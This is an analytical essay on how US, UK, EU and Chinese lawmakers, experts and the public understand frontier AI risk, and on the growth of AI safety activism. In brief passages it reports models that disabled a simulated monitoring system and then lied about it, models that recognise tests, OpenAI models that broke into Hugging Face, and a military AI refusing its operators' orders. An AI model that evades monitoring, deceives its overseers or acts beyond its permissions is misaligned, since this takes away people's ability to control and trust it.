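*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a roundtable that a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held with AI executives and academics on 16 April 2026. Members raised fake pornography, energy use, the war in Iran and leaks of government data through chatbots. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how a district could attract AI firms.

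Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Crane was clearly aware of the risk, but his question doesn't show how he thought that destruction might happen. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, didn't think AI would "kill us" but urged the government to fund safety research, because people need to know much more about how the models work.

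John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, came closer to the technical problem, perhaps without meaning to. He worried that a military AI might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had judged the action immoral. A machine that acted on a goal its operators couldn't override would be an example of loss of control, even though many people would want an AI to refuse in some of those cases.

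Congress became far more alarmed in September, when an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency". Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties, with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face hack, as speakers (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

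At the same time, two Republican senators and a Democrat were negotiating an AI safety bill. People with knowledge of the talks said the senators' main motive was Coxon's resignation (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack seven weeks earlier. The hack was much better evidence of what models can do than a resignation, so the senators may have been responding more to an insider's alarm than to their own reading of the facts.

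Other members did seek the facts. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the hack and the company's response. Writing them took some knowledge, though it may have been his staff's.

Sanders returned to the subject in December, calling AI a "national emergency" and asking Congress to ban superintelligence. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that Sanders conceded the experts' fears might be misplaced but would "rather be safe than sorry". Admitting this uncertainty made his speech more accurate than a confident prediction of doom or safety would have been, though it doesn't settle whether a ban is justified.

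### Where is the expertise in government?

The people in government who know most about frontier AI tend to work in technical bodies. The British government exempted its AI Security Institute, the largest employer in McAleese's count, from the usual civil service pay limits so that it could compete with AI companies for staff. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an incident report the institute published in August 2026 as one of the disclosures that followed that summer's AI break-ins.

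An MP's office has none of these advantages. García Martínez found that MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, while some members of the House of Lords have no staff at all. Few of these offices can give anyone much time to study AI. An expert institute in one department helps only if its knowledge reaches the MPs and peers who vote.

Ministers are better placed to hear from it. In a 2025 speech in Munich, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, warned that the danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. He described the risk accurately, but a minister's speech usually draws on work by officials, and it can't show how well the minister would have answered a follow-up question.

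Ministers also hear a lot from companies. lgonza used official disclosures to count 314 AI-related ministerial meetings at Kyle's department between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Industry participants outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one. Ministers may well have learned something from these meetings, since companies often know their technology best, but companies are also less likely to volunteer facts that would justify restricting them.

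The American equivalent of the British institute is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. IST's respondents, who apparently had mostly military uses in mind, complained that the government couldn't independently test AI systems. Only about 9 percent of those with government experience had worked at Commerce, so few would have seen the centre's work from the inside. Their complaint may be fairer to the Pentagon than to the government as a whole.

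Congress used to have its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and abolished in the 1990s, after the office had produced some 750 reports. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes its replacement, a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls it "better than nothing".

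Lobbyists, company briefings and fellowships fill much of the remaining gap in expertise. Samuel Hammond, whose think tank trains congressional staff in AI policy, says that aides often arrive knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". He benefits from demand for such training, but his account is plausible. In the first half of 2026, legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills, and presumably few of those legislators had a specialist on staff.

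Rebuilding the old office would cost about $100 million a year, by one estimate. Congress could easily afford it. Kosar thinks politicians hesitate because voters already believe Congress has too many staff.

### Does government action show understanding?

A government's actions are good evidence of understanding only if officials who misunderstood the risk would have been much less likely to take them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance that the officials behind a policy understand frontier AI risk. If officials who understand it would adopt the policy 60 percent of the time, and officials who don't would adopt it 50 percent of the time, then the chance that these officials understand, given that they adopted it, is

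(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 34 percent.

The policy has taught us almost nothing, because alarm or political pressure would have produced it nearly as often.

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which the US government could examine leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order could reflect an understanding that dangerous abilities may only be discovered through testing, or simply a wish for an early look at a useful technology. In August the White House gave a few companies an outline of the arrangement, LaCasse reports, but by September it had not published the details, and more than two dozen advocates had asked it to. Without those details, outsiders can't judge whether the tests would detect loss of control.

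The timing suggests that the officials who drafted the order saw release as the dangerous moment. But one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was still in internal testing. Access 30 days before release could come too late for a model that escapes during development.

On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further and used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaimed one. Officials evidently thought the models were powerful enough to justify drastic action. But export controls normally restrict what foreigners can obtain, so using them suggests more concern about misuse by other countries than about models acting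 on their own.

Sometimes officials appear to know about a risk and accept it. In January 2026 the Pentagon declared in its AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials there knew that AI systems might not do what people intend, but judged delay to be worse. That judgement often rests on the fear that China would win the race. A critic can think these officials badly wrong, but more briefings on alignment would probably not change their minds.

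Congress's failure to pass a law on frontier AI is also weak evidence of what its members know, because Congress passes few laws on anything. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed one enacted law as of 3 August 2026, on sexual images published without the subject's consent. Many of the other bills concern deepfakes, fraud and chatbots. Members may find those harms easier to understand, or they may simply hear about them from constituents. In June two House members released a draft of nearly 270 pages on governing frontier models, so at least some offices were working on the subject in detail.

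California has acted sooner. Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed a law requiring a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The new law shows that legislators see why companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own models. But its deadline is 1 January 2028, and legislators who expected AI to keep improving at its recent speed might have chosen an earlier one.

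### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act, approved in 2024, is poor evidence of what a typical member of parliament knows about AI. Hatz and colleagues call it the world's most comprehensive legislation on AI, and writing it must have taken considerable expertise, but specialists draft such laws, and most members vote on them with a party briefing. Germany's parliament may be better advised than most. It kept its equivalent of the Office of Technology Assessment, and was among the first to publish a study of generative AI, six months after ChatGPT appeared.

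China put an AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023. Some Chinese experts clearly know the subject, since they helped write the World Internet Conference's report on frontier AI safety. It is much harder for outsiders to tell how far their views reach the officials who make decisions, because those officials rarely have to answer sceptical questions in public. The planned law shows that China's leaders want to regulate AI, but they could want to control what chatbots tell people without fearing that they will lose control of the systems themselves.

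## Who has the more accurate picture: the public, officials or experts?

Experts know more than the public or most officials about what AI systems can do, and they have forecast AI progress better than the public has. But they disagree so widely about the chance of a catastrophe that nobody can show they are right. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who put it at effectively zero.

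That gap is too wide for "the expert view" to be the standard for judging other people's views. Researchers can still check whether people's beliefs about existing systems are correct, whether their past forecasts came true, and whether they recognise how much remains uncertain.

### What is settled and what is not

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the best guide to what experts agree on, because nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on it and its contributors differed on some points. They agree that developers can't reliably predict how a new model will behave or explain why it gives a particular answer. They also agree that models have become better at recognising when someone is testing them, so a test may fail to reveal a dangerous ability. In one laboratory study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some of the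 models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done.

Most of the dispute is about the future. Experts disagree about whether AI will ever have the ability, inclination and access that a loss of control would require, and they can't say whether progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue or speed up.

So it is mistaken to believe that AI companies fully understand their models, or that scientists have established either that AI will kill everyone or that it can't. Some lawmakers that ControlAI briefed got the basic facts wrong. Pollsters have rarely tested the public on them.

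Even correct knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, says that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By 8 May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks that take a person just over three hours with 80 percent success, on a test run by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities. If the two measures are comparable, that increase took about five months, whereas it would have taken about 18 at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. An official who read the report carefully in February could have been badly out of date by summer.

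### What do AI researchers think?

The largest survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), is three years old. It covers 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or at leading conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, reports that between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most respondents nevertheless thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

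The wording of a question affects experts' answers too. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe on most versions of the question, but 10 percent on the version about people being unable to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Naming the cause probably made extinction easier to imagine, as naming nuclear weapons did in YouGov's poll of the public.

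The answers about timing are even less consistent. Researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, and a 50 percent chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. Different researchers answered the two questions, so individuals weren't contradicting themselves, but the gap is a good reason not to take any single date or percentage from the survey very literally.

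Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that its method is sounder than critics think. The organisers found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes a badly skewed sample less likely, but they couldn't learn the opinions of people who never replied.

Researchers may have become more cautious since 2023, when they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Some of the apparent change could be due to the two surveys reaching different kinds of researchers.

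Public statements suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Employees who want the option to slow down don't necessarily want to slow down now. The signatures equal about a tenth of the workforce of the four companies in Olson's count, though some signatories work elsewhere. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the statement.

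In September, the prominent safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). His warning deserves attention because he has spent years on the problem, but it doesn't show how many of his colleagues agree.

### Do the experts know the arguments?

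AI experts aren't necessarily experts on frontier AI risk. Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academic researchers. Their opinions fell roughly into two groups. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Others expected advanced AI to behave more like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself.

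Field also asked the experts how well they knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on and gather resources. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name, while 21 percent knew it fairly well or better. Field's own summary says that only 21 percent "had heard of" it, which understates the experts' knowledge. Another term was "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of the experts who knew this second term well, 15 percent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

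Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research, not because they reject its premises. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. When Field gave the experts a short article to read, their opinions barely changed.

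People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the experts agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most were unfamiliar with the term for this idea, "instrumental convergence".

The sample may not be representative, because only about 10 percent of the people Field emailed took part and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the work. Still, the true share of AI experts who know the safety literature well is unlikely to be very high. A survey of "AI experts" therefore combines the views of people who have thought hard about catastrophic risk with those of people who work on something else.

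The experts' answers also show why one percentage can mislead. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 percent agreed with both. Holding both views is reasonable, but campaigners and critics could each quote only the figure that supports their side.

### The three groups side by side

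The best comparison of experts with the public comes from a 2025 Pew Research Center report. In 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 American AI experts the same questions. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a smaller gap in spring 2026. In its survey, 57.5 percent of experts expected a positive effect, almost the same share as among Pew's experts, but so did 42 percent of public participants. Those participants are probably less typical than Pew's respondents, because the institute runs these surveys every month and people who keep answering questions about AI may be unusually interested in it.

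On regulation and trust, Pew's experts and public were much closer. The table puts these results beside the nearest available questions to officials.

| Subject | Public | Officials | Experts | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a 10% chance of catastrophe | No comparable question | 26% (more than 10 million deaths before 2050) | 38–51% (an outcome as bad as extinction) | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues; Grace and colleagues |
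| Positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | No comparable question | 56% | Pew |
| AI companies should slow down or stop | 77% | No comparable question | More than half | Quinnipiac University Poll; Sandle |
| Main worry is that government will regulate too little | 58% | No comparable question | 56% | Pew |
| Support for regulating AI | 86% (independent safety standards) | 74% (local officials, 2023) | No comparable question | Quinnipiac University Poll; Hatz and colleagues |
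| Little or no confidence that companies will act responsibly | 59% | No comparable question | 55% | Pew |

The table shows that experts expect more good from AI than the public does, but more than half of them share the public's distrust of the companies and its worry about weak regulation. Public distrust may have grown since Pew's survey. In September 2026, 74 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 percent had a lot. Quinnipiac worded its question differently from Pew, so the apparent rise may not be real.

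The experts as a group may also be hopeful partly because most of them are men. In Pew's survey, 63 percent of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, but only 36 percent of female experts did.

Officials are the hardest group to judge. Their forecasts of losing control of AI varied widely, which is appropriate for a question that experts haven't settled. They seem more certain about biological weapons. According to Mauro, 70 percent of the national security practitioners said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found this surprising, because people who build biological AI models or have worked in a laboratory agree much less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is still hard to know how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, hinder would-be attackers. The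 officials may have seen secret intelligence, or they may be more certain than the evidence justifies.

### Whose forecasts came true?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers are now known.

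Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four AI tests, the specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 25 percent, and the superforecasters 10 percent. In July 2025, for example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists had put the chance of that at 8.6 percent and the superforecasters at 2.3 percent.

The same people had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply gloomy about technology. Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. A comparison group from the educated public did much worse, and a typical member would have ranked near the bottom of the tournament. But individual specialists and superforecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

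Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached a similar conclusion about the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

Some forecasts were far too conservative. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most,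 predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It had scored 94 percent by September.

Todd blames part of this last error on misreading the scale. When AI improves at a steady rate, a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10 to 20 percent. Anyone who expects the same two-point gain each time will predict progress that is far too slow.

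The Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey shows how quickly forecasts can become outdated. When it began on 20 April, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80 percent success on METR's test. The median forecasts for the end of the year were between three and four hours among experts, superforecasters and the public alike. Mythos passed the three-hour mark before the survey closed.

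Todd scored the forecasts informally and chose which ones to include. Some well-known predictions erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's writers (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. They later raised that estimate to about 75 percent. Most forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. They underestimated the systems' abilities more than the speed at which those systems would change everyday life.

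The public expects slower AI progress than experts or superforecasters do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median member of the public thought AI would not complete eight-hour tasks reliably until 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Yet the public is more pessimistic than the experts about AI's effects, which is evidence against the claim, sometimes made by critics, that people fear AI because they believe the industry's hype.

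People can also misread experts' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of its panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid progress" scenario, and the average answer was 23 percent. The institute first presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, but corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. An expected share is different from a probability. If everyone were certain that exactly 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero. The Institute for Security and Technology had made the opposite mistake by presenting a median probability of losing control as a share of respondents.

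### Why good forecasts don't settle the risk

In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risk to humanity, so the best forecasters included both worried people and relaxed ones. This result doesn't support the idea that people who were right about AI's progress must also be right about its dangers.

Faster progress weakens one common argument for ignoring the risk. In Field's survey, 42 percent of experts agreed that AI that outperforms humans was "too far away to be worth worrying about". That view is harder to defend now that AI is solving important open problems in mathematics decades before the median researcher expected. But someone who thinks people could always turn off a dangerous system can accept all of Todd's figures without becoming more worried.

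Three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the company leaders, whose forecasts were among the best. The leaders can forecast well because they see unreleased models and can partly make their own predictions come true. But the distrust is also reasonable, because leaders who know how fast a product will improve still face the temptation to sell it too early.

In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

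Even waiting until 2100 might not settle the argument. Suppose someone thinks today that the two groups are equally likely to be right. If the century ends without a catastrophe, the chance that the sceptics were right becomes

0.9988 / (0.9988 + 0.80) ≈ 56 percent.

More than 70 years of safety would have moved that person only from 50 to 56 percent, because the worried group also thought a safe century was the most likely outcome. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but it might leave nobody to learn from it. Evidence about how AI systems behave, such as whether they try to avoid shutdown, will probably be more useful than a long wait.

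The two groups' estimates were closer when they looked further ahead. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. So the groups disagree partly about how soon AI might do such harm, as well as about whether it will.

### Do people misjudge each other's opinions?

Politicians can understand AI well and still be wrong about what voters want. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) surveyed 3,765 American state politicians in 2012 and 2014. They compared the politicians' estimates of local opinion on nine issues with actual opinion. Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than those constituents actually were, and Republicans overestimated by more. One likely reason is that Republican citizens were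 especially likely to contact legislators at that time.

AI wasn't among the nine issues, and the bias may not apply to it, because it isn't obvious which position on AI is the conservative one. But the explanation for the bias could still be relevant. If politicians judge opinion by who contacts them, they will hear a lot from companies and from residents angry about data centres, and much less from people who quietly worry about losing control of AI.

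The little evidence on AI itself is mixed. Senior congressional staff were about right that few voters would rank AI or data centres among their top issues in the 2026 midterms. But staff who relied only on that ranking would have missed how much data centres could matter locally, which the NBC exit poll and the ballot measures showed.

President Trump may have misjudged the public mood in September, when he blamed the calls for a slowdown on "a lot of negative forces". *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which a majority of adults, between 55 and 77 percent, said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But Trump also said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he may know what the polls show and think the voters are wrong.

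Citizens also misjudge each other's views. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found that between 66 and 80 percent of Americans supported major climate policies, while the average American guessed that 37 to 43 percent did. If people make the same mistake about AI, someone worried about it could feel unusual despite being in a large majority.

There is no good evidence yet on whether people underestimate public concern about AI. A survey to find out would need careful design, because the accuracy of a guess depends on which poll it is compared with. A guess that 40 percent of Americans are worried that AI could end humanity is far too low compared with the 73 percent who told Quinnipiac they were concerned, but too high compared with the 27 percent of voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely. People who have no idea also tend to guess near the middle, so they can look as if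 they are underestimating any large majority.

Correcting the mistake, if it exists, might not produce many more campaigners. Some people would speak up once they knew that their neighbours agreed with them, but others might assume that, with so many people worried, someone else would act.

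## Does the movement rely too much on technical expertise and too little on activism?

Until 2023, almost everyone in the AI safety movement did research, worked at AI companies or advised officials. Campaigning through public pressure, such as petitions, protests and elections, has mostly developed since then. This late start is one reason the movement is small, because research institutes have no need to recruit members beyond their staff.

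Campaigning is scarce compared with both technical work and other political work on AI. Only about 7 percent of the people McAleese counted worked for advocacy groups, and most of the other non-technical staff studied policy or advised policymakers.

### Why did the movement start with inside work?

The early organisations saw the danger as an unsolved research problem. A law ordering companies to give machines the right goals achieves little if nobody knows how to do it, so the open letter of January 2015 called for research. The organisations' credibility with mainstream computer scientists, who had mostly ignored the arguments about extinction, also mattered. A researcher who hoped to persuade these scientists had good reason not to protest against their employers.

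According to Transformer, many people in the field also worked quietly because they feared that public and political attention might set off a race to build superintelligence. That fear was reasonable in 2014, given the part Bostrom's book played in the founding of OpenAI, but it is a poor reason for silence in 2026, when several companies are racing openly.

Katja Grace, who leads a large survey of AI researchers, wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who fear a machine that could destroy humanity can try to build a safer one first or try to prevent anyone from building it. Grace thought prevention was an obvious option to consider, but wrote that the people most worried about extinction had historically "dismissed and ignored" proposals to slow AI down, even though they readily agreed that nobody should speed it up. TYPE III AUDIO later recorded the essay for AGI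 Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course.

Some researchers still thought that slowing down could backfire. If companies stopped training new models for two years while chips kept improving, the first company to resume could make a sudden leap, leaving safety researchers less time to study the systems in between. This is a serious objection to a short pause, but a weaker one to a longer slowdown that also limits the supply of chips.

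The experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2024 still did not agree on what mistakes the movement had made. Some complained that it was too insular, and others that it had put people off with extreme views or by calling for a pause. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thought it had relied too much on fundraising and back-room deals. Ngo pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell people who seek influence to prevent a catastrophe from people who simply want power.

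### From the pause letter to a proposed ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter began with outreach to insiders, though it looked like a sudden public revolt. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports that the institute had personally approached researchers and people in the industry and collected hundreds of their signatures weeks before publication.

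No leading company paused, but *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of disputes over AI systems, credits the letter with starting a global debate about AI's risks. That was a considerable success for a letter that could not be enforced.

PauseAI began a couple of months later. It wants a halt to developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task) until effective regulation is in place. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles one of its volunteers, Laiba Rehman, who has paused her astrophysics degree at the University of Leicester because she believes AI could cause human extinction within two years. She has handed out leaflets, given talks and helped organise an emergency protest after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

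ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* sets out a more far-reaching aim, a ban on developing superintelligence. But the campaign group pursues it largely by meeting lawmakers one at a time, much as a lobbying firm would. Stop AI, an American group, uses civil disobedience such as blocking the entrances to OpenAI's offices. One of its founders, Guido Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in 2025 to protest against the race to build artificial general intelligence, but the company carried on with its work.

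In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported building it. The 2023 letter had called for only a six-month pause. Signatories of the 2025 statement included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. More than 100,000 people signed, by the institute's count.

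Even MIRI, the oldest of the technical institutes, turned to advocacy. Its president Nate Soares wrote a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The two met Senator Sanders in February 2026, and Soares spoke at the protest outside Anthropic's office in March. According to Transformer, they did this because they had realised they couldn't succeed alone.

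Grace previously argued for a slowdown and is now organising for one. In *Memo*, Grace (2026) proposes a membership group called Firebell. People would join by endorsing a statement that AI is a dire threat and an emergency. They would then "make noise" by talking to relatives at Thanksgiving, writing to politicians or ringing bells across a city at eight every evening. In mid-November the group was still a plan, and Grace was asking readers whether they would join.

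### Unions, religious groups and climate activists

*Transformer*'s article on the AI safety movement's need for "normies" criticised the movement for talking mostly to itself. Coalitions formed in 2026 are much broader. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of 42 organisations that endorse keeping humans in charge of AI. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. The list also includes the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America, alongside PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute.

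This alliance is much broader than the one behind the 2015 letter, though its size is easy to exaggerate. The teachers' union has well over a million members, but their leaders' endorsement doesn't make them campaigners, and many may never have heard of it. A teacher can also want humans in charge of AI because she dislikes automated marking, without thinking about extinction at all.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate body with a similar name, says it has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and the businessman Frank McCourt, and its members include think tanks such as the Atlantic Council. It plans to coordinate policy work and develop messages that turn concern into action. So far that makes it an alliance of professionals rather than a mass movement, though it could support one.

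Irreplaceable comes closer to popular organising. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched it in August 2026 to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI", according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). On 20 October it organised walkouts and rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group, has also taken up the subject. Much of the new activism comes from people who learned to organise in other movements, and they may build a large movement whether or not AI safety researchers join it.

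### How many people turn up?

Protests have become more frequent. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) describes one outside Downing Street in September, after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) reports two later events, a PauseAI rally and a London march led by giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

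| Protest in 2026 | Estimated turnout | Who supplied the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office, San Francisco, March | A few dozen to a couple of hundred | Transformer |
| OpenAI's office, San Francisco, 20 October | About two dozen | KQED |
| PauseAI rally, 21 November | Around 1,000 | Mills |
| March in central London, 5 December | Hundreds | Mills |

If the November figure is right, PauseAI drew about five times as many people as the highest estimate for March. But the November figure comes from a small news site, and crowd estimates are often wrong by a factor of two. The October walkout is hard to judge from one location. If each of the 50 sites had drawn two dozen people, the national total would have been 1,200, but a large university could easily have drawn more than an industrial district of San Francisco on a Tuesday.

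These numbers are tiny compared with the turnout at the climate strikes of September 2019, which organisers put at several million people worldwide. They may also include people who came for reasons other than frontier AI risk. Some of the protesters at OpenAI's office held signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and Extinction Rebellion's march opposed the expansion of data centres and called for controls on AI.

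Membership is even harder to measure. Counting paid staff leaves out volunteers, and counting online signatures overstates commitment because signing takes a few seconds.

### The case for expertise

People who favour inside work don't have to think public opinion unimportant. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments can reduce frontier AI risk only with rules that work in practice.
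2. Writing those rules takes people who understand both AI and government.
3. Officials listen to such people because they trust them to be accurate.
4. A popular campaign is likely to exaggerate, take sides or pick up other demands, which would damage that trust.
5. The movement should therefore put most of its effort into research and advice.

The second premise is hard to deny. A law requiring companies to "keep AI under control" can't be enforced until someone decides which tests a model must pass, who runs them and what happens if it fails. Protests can't settle those questions. Insiders have also achieved things without public pressure. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023, when few voters were asking for one.

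The fourth premise matters more, because campaigning and expertise don't conflict unless one damages the other. Anton Leicht, a policy commentator, argues for it in Transformer's article. Leicht thinks the movement's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. Demands that rally a crowd, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. Leicht also fears that a movement trying to address everyone's complaints about AI would end up neglecting extinction risk.

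The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement, and parted with him little more than two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. The remark embarrassed the organisation, which depends on the trust of scientists and officials. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down.

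But experts also make mistakes that damage trust, as the Institute for Security and Technology did when it publicised its own survey. Working on the inside doesn't guarantee accuracy, and outside campaigners can hire people to check their claims.

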